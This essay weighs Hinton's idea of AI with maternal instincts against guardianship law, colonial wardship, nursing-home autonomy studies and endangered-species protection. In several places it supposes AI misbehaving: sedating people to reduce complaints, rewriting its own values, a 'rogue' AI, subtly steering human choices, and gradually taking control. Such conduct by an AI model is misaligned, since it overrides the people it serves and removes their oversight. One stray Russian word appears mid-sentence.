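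Hinton said in Las Vegas that he did not know how to create an AI with maternal instincts, Entrepreneur reports. Nobody else knows either, but neuroscience is one place to look. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides an AI system into its architecture, its rule for learning from mistakes, and the training signals that determine what counts as a mistake. Researchers have largely mastered the first two but have explored training signals much less. The essay proposes that evolution gave the brain many highly specific signals, each training a different part to learn what the animal needs. If so, a mother's response to crying may be one of them, and engineers might find out how it works and build something similar.

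Present systems are a long way from that. In September 2026, Hinton said that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them, "not our well-being" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

Copying one signal could also go badly wrong. Someone who only wants a baby's crying to stop could feed the baby or shut the nursery door. Most parents don't shut the door, because they care about the baby as well as the noise. An AI that learned to reduce human complaints might find it easier to sedate people, or to breed people who complained less, than to help them. So the engineers would have to build in concern for the person complaining, which is much harder to measure than complaints.

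The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that an AI could have maternal instincts. As Boran reports the argument, these instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate caring. Simulated care might be enough for a child if it stayed reliable for 18 years. Thagard's objection is stronger as a doubt about that reliability, because simulated care might stop when the incentives changed. But hormones may not be the only thing that can make care last, and they don't guarantee it, since human mothers sometimes abandon their babies.

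听雨's article raises a simpler problem. Mothers protect their own babies, so why would an AI treat humans as its own? An AI shares no genes with us, so the evolutionary reason for a mother's care does not apply. But in her column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik notes that aunts, older siblings and unrelated adults have always helped to raise children. She also argues that care does not depend on getting anything back, since a carer's own interests expand to include the other person's. An AI that cared in this way would have a reason to look after people even when they were no use to it, unlike the owners of American working horses. It would not need to be related to us to care about us, but someone would still have to make it care.

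Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, responded to Hinton by proposing to build two drives into AI, empathy and submission to humans. The второй drive would make the AI a servant rather than a mother, because a mother doesn't have to obey her baby and can decide for it on matters such as vaccination.

### What if she changes her mind?

An AI clever enough to be our guardian could presumably rewrite its own code, including the part that made it care. Hinton said in the December conversation that it could but would not want to. Most mothers would not want to switch off their maternal instincts, because they know what would happen to the baby.

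This is a good answer to the worry that an AI might choose to stop caring, but it does not cover changes that nobody chooses. A mother who would never take a pill to stop loving her child can still become depressed or exhausted, and an AI that kept rewriting itself might damage its concern for people by mistake. Hinton seems to have become less sure. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), citing a Spanish news agency, reports that in October 2026 he questioned whether developers could give an AI a protective disposition that would survive changes to its code.

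Hinton also accepts that a "rogue mother" might want to harm the baby, and expects other AI mothers to restrain her, since humans couldn't. With several guardians, people could at least appeal to another AI as capable as the first. This protection would be weaker if the AIs were near-copies, because they might all go wrong in the same way. Humans would also have no say in how the AIs settled their disagreements.

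Boran calls Hinton's picture of motherhood sexist because it treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural. That seems right about the wording, but Hinton could say "parent" instead and keep the proposal. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a mother of two, makes a criticism that would still apply. She writes that maternal instinct is more like a phase than an infinite reservoir. Some nights it gives way to exhaustion, and when it never ends, it can turn into control presented as concern. One commenter replied that mothers get exhausted and care about other things because they are human, and that nobody has to build an AI like that. This answers the point about exhaustion, but it makes control more likely, if anything, because a mother who cares about other things has a reason to let her children go.

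Hinton freely admitted that the idea "is not very good", according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of a lecture he gave that January. In the interview about the cats, he was a little more optimistic than a year or two earlier, because he now thought it possible to design AI that cares about us.

### Babies grow up

A human mother's job is to raise a child who will no longer need her. Gopnik describes the morality of being a parent as taking a creature that cannot make its own decisions and turning it into one that can. (In her column, humans are the parents and AIs the children, which is also the preferred arrangement in the LessWrong post.) By that standard, an AI mother would succeed to the extent that we became able to make our own decisions.

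In Hinton's analogy of AI as a mother and humans as her babies, the babies do not seem to grow up. On one of his slides, quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, he says that AI should want humans "to realize their full but rather limited potential". In the December conversation he said that mothers want the best even for a disabled child who is "never going to be as smart as them". ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026) reports his prediction that people will one day fail to understand things that AI tells them, just as rats do not understand prime numbers. A four-year-old doesn't understand prime numbers either but can grow into understanding them, which we could not do with what AI tells us if we are like the rat.

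In a conversation transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Hinton said he suspected that AI would eventually get better than us at everything, but one area at a time. Under the relative rule, guardianship would then also arrive one area at a time. People would lose the final say over medicine, then perhaps over money, then over their children's schooling, and each step would look reasonable because the AI really was better at it. This would reverse Denning's dwindling right, with the AI starting as an adviser and ending up in control.

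Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher, objects that Hinton's proposal gives up too much, and wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Hinton could reply that she assumes people will have a choice, and that if a superior AI is coming anyway, a loving one is better than an indifferent one. That is a reason to want an AI that cares about us, but it does not follow that the AI should be in charge of us. Parents often love their grown-up children as much as ever, but no longer make their decisions for them.

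Hinton's comparison might extend to a case he does not discuss, in which a treatment could make the disabled child as capable as its mother, and the child wanted it. A mother who cared more about the child than about keeping her position would help the child get it. An AI mother of that kind would presumably help people who wanted to enhance themselves, and might let them catch up with her. Human parents let go partly because they grow old and need someone to take over from them, pressures an AI need not face. If no treatment existed, or if humans did not want to become so different from what they are, they would remain wards under the relative rule however much she loved them.

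## What happens to wards who are not expected to grow up?

Some people already live under guardianship with no set end date. Courts appoint guardians for adults with dementia, brain injuries or intellectual disabilities, often for life. Governments have also declared whole peoples their wards, on the theory that those peoples were still in their childhood. Humans who could never catch up with a superior AI would have more in common with these wards than with ordinary children.

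### How an adult becomes a ward

In the United States, guardianship of an adult usually starts when a relative, a hospital or a government agency asks a court to appoint a guardian. A judge then decides whether the person can manage their own affairs. Someone who gets a guardian may lose the right to decide where to live, how to spend money and which medical treatment to have, and sometimes the right to vote or marry, according to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*. The guardian is usually a relative. Some states use "conservator" either for any guardian of an adult or only for one who handles money.

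It is harder to establish whether an adult can manage than whether a child has turned 18. *Beyond Guardianship* (2018), a report by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, concludes that courts rely too heavily on doctors who lack the training and information to judge this. Having a lawyer seems to help people avoid guardianship. Disability Scoop's *Adults In Guardianships Often Never Receive Legal Counsel* (2024) describes a review of cases in Maine, where courts appointed a guardian in 77% of them. The share fell by as much as 15% when the person had a lawyer, though people with lawyers may have had stronger cases.

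Judges can let a ward keep the rights he or she is still able to use, but they seldom do. *Understanding the Gap* cites a 2007 study in which courts limited the guardian's powers in fewer than 10% of cases. Some judges take away all the rights at the start, partly because of the cost of returning to court. If a ward's dementia gets worse, a guardian with limited powers has to go back to ask for more, and the ward's own savings normally pay for the lawyers.

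A ward may have to pass a harder test than the fixed standard of competence that frees everyone else at 18. A lawyer told the council about a father who sought guardianship of his adult daughter, who had a mild cognitive impairment, because she had put a profile on a dating website. The judge agreed that this exposed her to sexual exploitation and that she needed a guardian. The danger was real, but about a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 24 were using dating sites at around that time, and nobody proposed that they all needed guardians. Some courts have also required wards to show knowledge of politics before letting them vote, which other voters do not have to do.

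Still, guardianship does some people a lot of good. A man with advanced dementia who would give his savings to any caller is better off if somebody can stop him. Most guardians provide essential care, according to *Guardianship Termination and Restoration of Rights* (Wood and Pogach, 2018).

### Counting wards and catching thieves

Nobody knows how many American adults have guardians. The usual estimate is 1.3 million, or roughly one adult in 200, with at least $50 billion in assets between them. The National Center for State Courts extrapolated the 1.3 million figure from the few states that had numbers. Its researchers had calculated 1.5 million in 2011, according to the National Center on Elder Abuse's *Guardianship and Elder Mistreatment*. In *Environmental Scan of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud*, Teaster, Wood and colleagues (2023) still considered 1.3 million the best estimate, and found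 at least 14 states that could readily count their cases.

The data on abuse by guardians are worse. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, reviewed 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained a total of $5.4 million, according to FEDweek's *Retirement & Financial Planning Report*. Because these cases were selected, they don't show how often guardians steal. None of the state officials Teaster and colleagues consulted could provide the number of confirmed cases of abuse. Press accounts suggest that relatives and carers who are not guardians steal from old people more often than guardians do, typically by misusing a power of attorney.

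Guardianship is especially hard to police because courts are supposed to keep checking on the ward for years after the verdict, when most other cases would be over. In practice, they often depend on the guardian's own reports, which sometimes nobody reads. Some places send visitors to check on wards, but most do not.

### Getting out

A court can restore a ward's rights if the ward recovers, if the ward now has enough help to manage without a guardian, or if new evidence shows that the ward never met the legal test. Courts rarely do this: Wood and Pogach cite a study that found 275 terminations of guardianship in four states over three years, or about 23 per state per year. The number would be low even in a perfect system, since many wards have dementia and will not recover, but nobody knows how many of the others could manage without a guardian.

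Only 12 states guarantee a lawyer to a ward who wants to end the guardianship. Elsewhere, wards can seldom afford one, and some lawyers hesitate to represent them because it is unclear how someone a court has declared unable to make contracts can hire a lawyer. The guardian may oppose the request, either to protect the ward or to keep being paid. In *Right to Counsel in Restoration of Rights Cases*, Pollock and Rusciano add that guardians, lawyers and judges can confuse needing help with being unable to decide. A person who needs help to wash or dress may still know where she wants to live.

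In her mid-thirties, a woman in Washington, DC, got a guardian because she was too ill to consent to life-saving treatment. She survived and went to a nursing home. She wanted to leave and apparently could have lived outside it, but her guardian, a relative, would not help her plan the move. The emergency that had justified the guardianship was long over, but she needed a lawyer and a court case to get her rights back.

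### Britney Spears

The most famous American ward was the pop star Britney Spears. Her father gained control of her personal and financial affairs in 2008, after a public breakdown that had put her in hospital (Thompson, 2021). Over the next decade she released four albums and performed for several years in Las Vegas. Her estate paid the lawyers on both sides, and it paid her father about $16,000 a month plus a share of the revenue from some of her shows.

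In June 2021 Spears told the court that the people in charge of her had made her perform and take lithium against her will, and would not let her have a contraceptive device removed. She said she had not known she could ask to end the arrangement. Her father maintained he had acted in her interests and rescued her finances. The judge suspended him that September and ended the conservatorship in November.

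Spears's case is unusual. Thompson reports that most guardianships are run by relatives and benefit the ward, and few wards earn the money that pays their guardian. But the case shows a problem that could arise under any guardian. Spears's supporters pointed to her tours as proof that she could run her own life, while someone who favoured the conservatorship could point to the same tours as proof that it was working. If a ward's successes are credited to her guardian and her failures are taken as proof that she still needs one, she cannot show that she is ready to leave. People whose affairs went well under a superior AI would have the same difficulty showing that they could manage without it.

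### Help without a guardian

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006), people with disabilities have legal capacity "on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life", and governments must provide the support people need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that count in law, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. Mental capacity is the ability to make such decisions well, which varies from person to person and from day to day. Guardianship treats a lack of mental capacity as a reason to take away legal capacity, but Article 12 does not allow this.

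In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that countries must abolish any system in which someone else decides for a disabled adult based on that adult's supposed best interests. They should replace it with supported decision-making, in which the person gets help but keeps the legal right to decide. If nobody can find out what the person wants after a serious effort, the decision should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

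Many governments and psychiatrists think the committee's position goes too far. Canada and Australia joined the convention on the understanding that guardians could still decide for people in some circumstances, and the United States has signed it but never ratified it. A woman in a coma cannot make decisions however much help she gets, so someone else has to, whatever the law calls it. A man in a manic episode may clearly say he wants to give away his house, then bitterly regret it a month later. The committee's position is persuasive for the large number of people who can say what they want with some help, but less convincing in cases like these.

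In supported decision-making, a person often chooses a few trusted people, such as a sister or an old friend, to explain the options, come to appointments and help communicate the decision. Jamie Beck, 27, was the first person in Indiana whose guardianship a court ended in favour of such an arrangement. The Guardianship Bill of Rights Act, which would promote supported decision-making nationally, went to Congress in March 2026, according to Congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026).

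The evidence on how well supported decision-making works is encouraging but limited. In a two-year pilot in Massachusetts, nine people with disabilities used supporters to help them make decisions about health, money and work. The evaluators reported that the participants became more confident and found no sign that anyone had exploited them, but nine volunteers with supporters they trusted were a weak test. In a 2013 review, the legal scholar Nina Kohn and two co-authors found almost no research on what supporters actually do. They worried that a supporter could in effect make the person's decisions without court oversight.

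Psychiatrists have run larger trials of something similar, the joint crisis plan, in which a patient who is well agrees with staff on what should happen in the next crisis. In an English trial of 160 people published in 2004, 13% of those with plans were later compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of the rest. A trial of 569 people published in 2013 found practically no difference. Interviews suggested that some staff in the second trial had not taken the plans seriously. If so, a right to take part in a decision did little for patients when the people with power over them were not interested.

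A superior AI could be very good at helping people make their own decisions, because it could explain things clearly and with endless patience. It could also steer them much more subtly than a bossy relative can. People might then keep every legal right to decide and still choose whatever the AI intended.

### A nation in its childhood

Wardship for whole peoples in the United States goes back to *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831). Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land and had passed laws abolishing their government and extending its own authority over their territory. The Cherokees, who had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper partly in their own script, sued in the Supreme Court as a foreign state to block the laws. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that they were a "domestic dependent nation", whose relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". Since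 they were not a foreign state, the Court could not hear the case.

The first effect of likening the Cherokees to a ward was that they lost their lawsuit. A year later, in a case brought by a missionary, the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Federal troops still drove most of the Cherokees west in 1838, and several thousand people died.

Marshall had only compared the tribes to wards, but in *United States v. Kagama* (1886) the justices treated wardship as a source of federal power. Congress had recently made murder among Indians on reservations a federal crime, and Kagama, accused of killing another Indian in California, argued that it had no right to do so. The justices based that right on the tribes' weakness, from which "there arises the duty of protection, and with it the power", because they could not find it in the clause of the Constitution that covers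 trade with the tribes. They admitted that this weakness was "so largely due to the course of dealing of the Federal Government".

The argument resembles Locke's account of parents, whose power over a child comes from their duty to look after it. But Locke's parents did not cause the child's helplessness by taking its land. If a guardian can gain authority over people by making them dependent, it always has an incentive to do so, and its claim grows stronger the more harm it does.

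*Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) removed most of the limits on Congress as guardian of Native American tribes. Under an 1867 treaty, nobody could take more land from the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation unless three quarters of the tribes' adult men signed. In 1892 federal commissioners collected signatures for a sale. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, argued that there were too few signatures and that interpreters had misled the signers. Congress approved a version of the deal anyway. The Court held that Congress could break the treaty, and that judges must presume it had acted in "perfect good faith" towards its wards. It described the loss of more than two million acres as "a mere change in the form of investment".

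An ordinary guardian who sold a ward's house in breach of a contract would have to explain the sale to a judge. Lone Wolf's guardian was the United States, which passed a law that broke its own promise, and its courts declined to consider whether selling the land had been good for the ward.

### The trust accounts

Meanwhile, Congress had begun breaking up reservations into individual plots. Under an 1887 act, the government held each plot in trust for its Indian owner for 25 years, supposedly while the owner learned to manage it, and sold much of the remaining land to settlers. A 1906 law let officials end the trust early for owners they judged "competent". These owners then had to pay property tax and could sell their land, and many soon lost it. So a finding of competence could also serve the interests of the guardian, or of the settlers who influenced it. Between 1887 and 1934, Indian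 landholdings shrank from about 138 million acres to roughly 50 million.

In 1934 Congress extended the remaining trusts indefinitely. The government kept leasing the land for grazing, timber and oil, and was supposed to pay the income into accounts for the owners. In 1996 Elouise Cobell, a banker and member of the Blackfeet Nation in Montana, sued on behalf of several hundred thousand owners to make the government account for the money. It could not, because many records were missing or had never existed. In 1999 a federal judge ruled that the government had breached its duties, and held two cabinet secretaries in contempt for failing to produce documents.

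Nobody could say confidently how much money was missing. The plaintiffs spoke of tens of billions of dollars. A judge put the figure at $456 million in 2008, but an appeals court threw that out. The two sides settled in 2009 for $3.4 billion. Of that, $1.5 billion was for the account holders, and most of the rest was for buying tiny shares of land that heirs had inherited. Cobell died in 2011, before the first payments went out.

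This was progress compared with Lone Wolf's case, because the wards sued their guardian and the guardian paid. They succeeded only because one part of the government was willing to rule against another, and officials obeyed. Even then, the settlement took 13 years, although everyone agreed that the money belonged to the wards.

Abolishing the guardian would not have solved the problem either. In 1953 Congress resolved to free Indians from wardship as quickly as possible, and over the following years it ended the federal government's special relationship with more than 100 tribes. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost their hospital and began selling lakeside land to pay their taxes, and Congress restored their status in 1973. Many tribes had wanted the government to keep its promises of land and services but stop running their affairs. Since 1975 tribes have been able to take over many federal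 programmes, which is much closer to supported decision-making than to guardianship or abandonment.

### The Northern Territory's register

In 1953, the legislature of Australia's Northern Territory passed a Welfare Ordinance that never mentioned Aboriginal people. It allowed officials to declare someone a ward if they thought the person needed special care because of their way of life, their inability to manage their affairs, their social habits or the company they kept. Nobody with the right to vote could be declared a ward. Almost every non-Aboriginal adult in the Territory could vote, so in practice the ordinance applied almost entirely to Aboriginal people.

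When the ordinance came into force in 1957, the register of wards listed more than 15,000 people, nearly everyone in the Territory whom officials classed as a "full-blood" Aboriginal person. The Director of Welfare became their legal guardian and could decide where they lived and control their property. A ward needed his permission to marry anyone who was not a ward. Paul Hasluck, the minister responsible, defended the system as temporary help based on need rather than race. But officials had listed almost a whole population, so they can hardly have examined each person's needs carefully.

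The painter Albert Namatjira, famous for his watercolours of central Australia, was one of the few Aboriginal people whom officials left off the list of wards. He could vote and buy alcohol, while most of his relatives and friends could not. In 1958 a court convicted him of supplying alcohol to a fellow artist who was a ward. He served two months in custody and died the next year. His exemption had not freed him from the system, because the people he shared his life with were still in it. An AI guardian that judged one person competent, but not that person's family, might leave them in the same position.

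### Mill's despot

The most respectable defence of this kind of rule comes from John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years while it ruled much of India. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may not interfere with an adult merely for the adult's own good. As the National Council on Disability points out, he made an exception for "backward states of society", in which a whole people could be considered in its "nonage", or legal childhood. Mill thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern such people, "provided the end be their improvement" and it actually improved them.

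Mill meant the despotism he defended to be temporary. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he compared it to leading-strings, the straps parents used to hold up a toddler, and accepted it only as a way of teaching people to walk alone. American wardship failed by that standard. Fifty-five years after Marshall compared the tribes to wards, the justices in *Kagama* described the tribes as more helpless than ever and took this as grounds for more control.

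In the same book he also warned that one people may keep another as "a human cattle farm" for its own profit, and that settlers would press their government to let them do it. His remedy was to leave governing to professional administrators with long experience of the country. But these administrators would also come from the ruling people, and they would still decide when their pupils were ready.

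There is also a practical objection, which the historian Thomas Macaulay had made in 1825. He compared politicians who think no people should be free until it is fit for freedom to a fool who will not go into the water until he can swim. People learn to govern largely by governing. Mill agreed with this when he wrote about England, where he valued juries and local councils partly for the practice they gave. A despot who withholds that practice can go on reporting, quite truthfully, that the pupils are not ready. (Some governments have since gone to the opposite extreme with isolated peoples, and leave them uncontacted.)

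An AI guardian could argue from a real advantage in ability, which Mill's colonial officials lacked. The Cherokees were able to run a country, and the childhood of colonised peoples was a fiction that served the colonisers. Under the fixed standard of competence, though, a superior AI's greater ability would not make us its wards.

### A judge with something to gain

In both kinds of wardship, the guardian has too much influence over whether the ward is judged to still need a guardian. For American adults, a separate judge decides, but learns about the ward's progress largely from the guardian. When whole peoples were wards, the same government was their guardian and decided whether they still needed one. Either kind of guardian may profit when the ward is judged less capable, through fees, land or cheap labour.

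Fear of blame contributes to the problem, as well as greed. If a ward moves into her own flat and sets fire to the kitchen, people will ask why her guardian allowed it, but probably nobody will question her spending ten years in a nursing home that she could have left. A conscientious guardian who wants to avoid blame will therefore tend to keep wards in institutions. An AI would not need our land or a monthly salary, but it would have the same tendency if its designers had taught it to prevent accidents and had no good way to measure lost freedom.

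Wardship can also cause the incapacity used to justify it. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* describes how nursing homes can make residents more dependent, which people then blame on old age. In the 1970s, two psychologists tried to find out how much of this decline was reversible.

### A plant to look after

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran their experiment on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home, which they picked because the residents were similar. They assigned the treatments to the floors at random, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*. On the fourth floor, the home's administrator gave a talk that stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves. Residents could choose a plant to look after and decide which night to watch a film. On the second floor, the talk stressed the staff's responsibility for keeping residents happy. These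 residents also got plants, but the nurses watered them, and the staff told residents which night they would watch the film.

These small freedoms appeared to have large effects. Langer and Rodin report in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) that the fourth-floor residents became more alert, more active and happier than those on the second floor. Three weeks after the talks, interviewers and nurses rated 93% of the fourth-floor group as improved overall, compared with 21% of the second-floor group.

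The follow-up made the study famous. After 18 months, 7 of 47 people on the fourth floor (15%) had died, against 13 of 44 on the second (30%). For years, psychology textbooks presented this as evidence that a little control could keep old people alive. But Langer and Rodin had made a calculation error. In a 1978 correction, they called the result "only marginally significant" and asked for a more cautious interpretation. According to the psychologist Christopher Green (2014), the test statistic fell from 3.14 to 1.74, so a gap this large would appear by chance about 8% of the time even if the treatment did nothing. By 2014, other scholarly works had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times, according to *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* in McKnight's.

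The experiment also had only one floor per treatment, so even if the arithmetic had been right, anything else that differed between the floors, such as a kinder night nurse or a stomach bug, could have produced the result. It is decent evidence that small choices cheered people up for a few weeks, but a poor basis for concluding that those choices helped anyone live longer.

Later research supports the modest conclusion. *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) combined studies of people in residential homes. Residents who felt more autonomous had higher well-being, with a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Those who felt controlled had somewhat lower well-being (−0.16). Some of this may be because healthy, cheerful residents find it easier to get their own way. Bradshaw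 and colleagues found only two randomised trials, in which support for autonomy reduced residents' anxiety or made them more active.

### When the visits stopped

Richard Schulz ran another experiment in 1976, with 40 residents of a retirement home in North Carolina. Students visited some of them for two months. One group decided when the students came and how long they stayed. A second group had no say but knew the times in advance. A third got visits without warning, and a fourth got none. The first two groups did equally well, and both became healthier and more active than the other two. This suggests that control itself may not have produced the benefit. A reliable keeper that told its humans exactly what to expect might help them about as much as one that gave them control.

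The students then stopped visiting, and Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years later. Those who had benefited from the visits had declined sharply, while the others had stayed about the same. Staff now rated the health and enthusiasm for life of those who had benefited below those of the others. The groups had only ten people each, so the results are uncertain, but the researchers were troubled enough to write about whether such experiments are ethical.

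Schulz and Hanusa suggested that the residents in Connecticut kept their gains because they had come to see themselves as responsible for their own lives, and nobody took that responsibility away. In North Carolina, the gains had depended on visits from a particular student. If they are right, an AI that let humans run a few things for a while and then took back control might leave us worse off than if it had never offered.

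## How safe and how free is a protected species?

A wild spotted owl finds its own mate, hunts for itself and never meets the officials who decide whether loggers may cut down its nest tree. It has far more autonomy than a pet dog, and nobody assesses its competence, as a court does with a ward. But nobody feeds it in a hard winter, and its protectors have committed only to preserving the species.

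The commitment to protect a species is mostly a legal one. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 is among the strictest laws of its kind, so if protection is unreliable under that law, it is probably even less reliable in most other places.

### How the law works

Anyone can ask the US government to list a species as endangered (in danger of extinction in all or a significant part of its range) or threatened (likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future). Officials must then decide whether the species qualifies based on the scientific evidence alone, ignoring the cost.

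Nobody may "take" a species listed as endangered. According to Reuters' *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections* (2026), the legal definition of "take" covers harassing, harming, hunting, wounding, killing and capturing an animal, or trying to. The ban applies to threatened species only if officials issue a regulation extending it to them.

The Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) explains that federal agencies must also make sure that nothing they do, pay for or permit is likely to jeopardise a listed species or damage habitat designated as critical to it. An agency planning a dam, for example, has to consult government biologists, who write an opinion on how the dam would affect the species. If the dam would jeopardise the species, the biologists must suggest an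 alternative if there is one. Otherwise, they estimate how many animals the dam will harm and exempt that number from the ban. So even at its strictest, the law lets a project kill some animals as long as the species survives.

Protected animals can't bring a complaint themselves, but the US Endangered Species Act lets any citizen sue on their behalf, including against the government. Pets have no comparable safeguard.

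### A small fish and a large dam

The safeguard had its most famous success in 1978. In 1973, the zoologist David Etnier found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, while snorkelling in the Little Tennessee River. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, was already building the Tellico Dam downstream, which would flood the fish's only known habitat. Officials listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and a law student, Hiram Hill, and several others sued to stop the dam.

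By the time *TVA v. Hill* reached the Supreme Court, the dam was nearly finished and had cost over $100 million. The Court still ruled for the fish, six to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to stop extinctions "whatever the cost".

Congress responded to the Supreme Court's ruling for the fish by creating a committee of senior officials, soon nicknamed the God Squad, that could exempt a project even if it would wipe out a species. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. One member, the economist Charles Schultze, pointed out that although the dam was 95% complete, finishing it would still cost more than its benefits were worth.

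Then Congress added a few lines to a spending bill, ordering the TVA to finish the dam regardless of the Act. President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, undoing the Supreme Court's judgment after 15 months, and the reservoir began to fill two months later. The snail darter's protection was as strong as a law can make it, but Congress could change the law, just as it had been able to break its treaty with the Kiowa.

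The darter survived anyway. Biologists had moved some to another river and later found more elsewhere, and the fish came off the list in 2022. In 2025 researchers at Yale argued that it had always been an eastern population of the stargazing darter, not a separate species.

### Fifteen minutes for the Gulf

The committee granted only two exemptions in its first 47 years, one in 1979 and one in 1992. To grant one under its ordinary rules, it must find, among other things, that there is no reasonable alternative to the project and that the project's benefits outweigh those of doing something else.

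But under the Act, the committee "shall grant" any exemption that the Secretary of Defense finds necessary for national security. Pete Hegseth was the first to use this provision, in March 2026, for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that a halt to drilling would disrupt the armed forces and help Iran and Russia. The committee agreed unanimously at a 15-minute meeting, according to the trade magazine WorkBoat. The Endangered Species Committee (2026) reasoned that it did not need to apply its usual tests because Hegseth's finding left it no choice.

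The exemption is also broad. It covers all existing leases in the area and new ones issued up to 2029, each of which may last 40 years. The Gulf is home to Rice's whale. The government's most recent assessment, in 2022, estimated that 51 remained. Government biologists had concluded in 2025 that drilling could jeopardise the whale's survival without extra precautions, mainly against ships hitting it. The committee ordered companies to continue the precautions already in the drilling programme, but the order seems to leave out those the biologists had added to protect the whale.

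*Endangered Species Committee Exempts Oil and Gas Activities in the Gulf*, from the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, notes that Hegseth's main evidence that drilling might stop was that environmental groups kept suing to enforce the Act. The whale's defenders had used the one safeguard open to them, and the government treated this as a reason to remove its protection. Farah (2026) reports in *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis after ‘God Squad’* that in June a judge dismissed a challenge to the biologists' analysis because the exemption had made the case moot. Other groups have sued over the exemption itself.

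### What counts as harm

The larger changes of 2026 did not need the committee or Congress. They depend on the meaning of "harm" in the ban on taking animals. For decades, officials had read the word to include "significant habitat modification or degradation", a phrase quoted in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Kills Protections for Endangered Wildlife Habitat* (2026). Under that reading, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1995, someone who cut down an owl's forest could break the law without touching an owl.

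The Trump administration proposed dropping this definition in April 2025 and dropped it in July 2026. Officials said they were returning to the Act's original meaning after a 2024 Supreme Court decision reduced agencies' freedom to interpret such laws. They also called the old definition an intrusion on private property, according to NPR's *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026).

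The new rule took effect on 14 September. The same day Brian Nesvik, the director of the US Fish and Wildlife Service, went further in a memo instructing his staff to treat a killing as illegal only if someone meant to kill the animal. "Felling a tree is not a take of the bats roosting in it", he wrote, unless the purpose was to kill or catch the bats. The service had previously held people responsible for accidental killings too. In ABC News' *Trump administration allows inadvertent killing of endangered species* (2026), Dan Ashe, who ran the service under President Obama, calls the change "a huge loophole" because it excuses people even from consequences they can easily foresee. The Interior Department replied that hunting, shooting and trapping protected animals remain illegal.

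Two more rules took effect on 20 August. One made it easier to leave land out of a species' critical habitat. The other ended automatic protection for species newly listed as threatened, so officials must now write a separate rule to protect each one. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) notes that both resemble rules from Trump's first term, which the Biden administration had reversed.

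| Protection | Before these changes | In autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat of an endangered animal | Destroying it could count as illegal harm | Destroying it is not in itself harm |
| Accidental killing | Illegal without a permit | Federal officials no longer treat it as illegal |
| Species newly listed as threatened | Usually protected at once | Protected only if officials write a rule for that species |
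| Agencies' duty not to jeopardise a species | In force | In force, but not for oil and gas in the Gulf |

The changes may not last. Environmental groups sued in July, and 20 states and Washington, DC, followed in September. In October the Justice Department was defending the harm rule in court, according to *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (Fortozo, 2026). Another coalition sued that month over the rule on threatened species. In mid-November, *Extinction Is Forever, Intentional or Not* (Bittel, 2026) still described habitat destruction as permitted. Congress has not changed the Act's text, so a court or a later president could restore the old reading.

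The difference between meaning to kill an animal and knowing it will die matters a great deal for the comparison with AI. Habitat loss is the biggest cause of endangerment in the United States, and most of the loggers and builders responsible don't want to harm the animals. A superior AI could likewise keep a sincere promise never to set out to kill a human being, yet cause people to starve by covering farmland with solar panels.

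### Does protection work?

Bittel, writing for an environmental group, calls the Act remarkably successful because only 32 of the 1,700 or so species listed since 1973 have gone extinct. The figure is encouraging but is weak evidence by itself. Some of the 32 had probably died out before anyone listed them, which makes the record look worse than it is. More importantly, most listed species have not recovered, and nobody can directly observe what would have happened to them without the law.

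Penny Langhammer and colleagues addressed this last problem in *The positive impact of conservation action*, published in *Science* in 2024. They found 186 studies, containing 665 separate comparisons, that had tracked a species or ecosystem over time under some form of protection and had also measured, or credibly estimated, what happened without it. Suppose a protected population falls from 100 animals to 80, while a similar unprotected one falls to 50. Langhammer's team counted this as a success because protection had slowed the decline, although a before-and-after count of the protected population alone would make it look like a failure.

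Compared with no protection, protection helped in two thirds of cases. Conditions improved in about 45% of cases and got worse more slowly in about 21%. Controlling invasive species, restoring habitat and setting up protected areas all worked well on average. In the remaining third, protection made no difference or the outcome was worse with it. One Australian marine reserve ended up with fewer seahorses, probably because the reserve also suited their predators.

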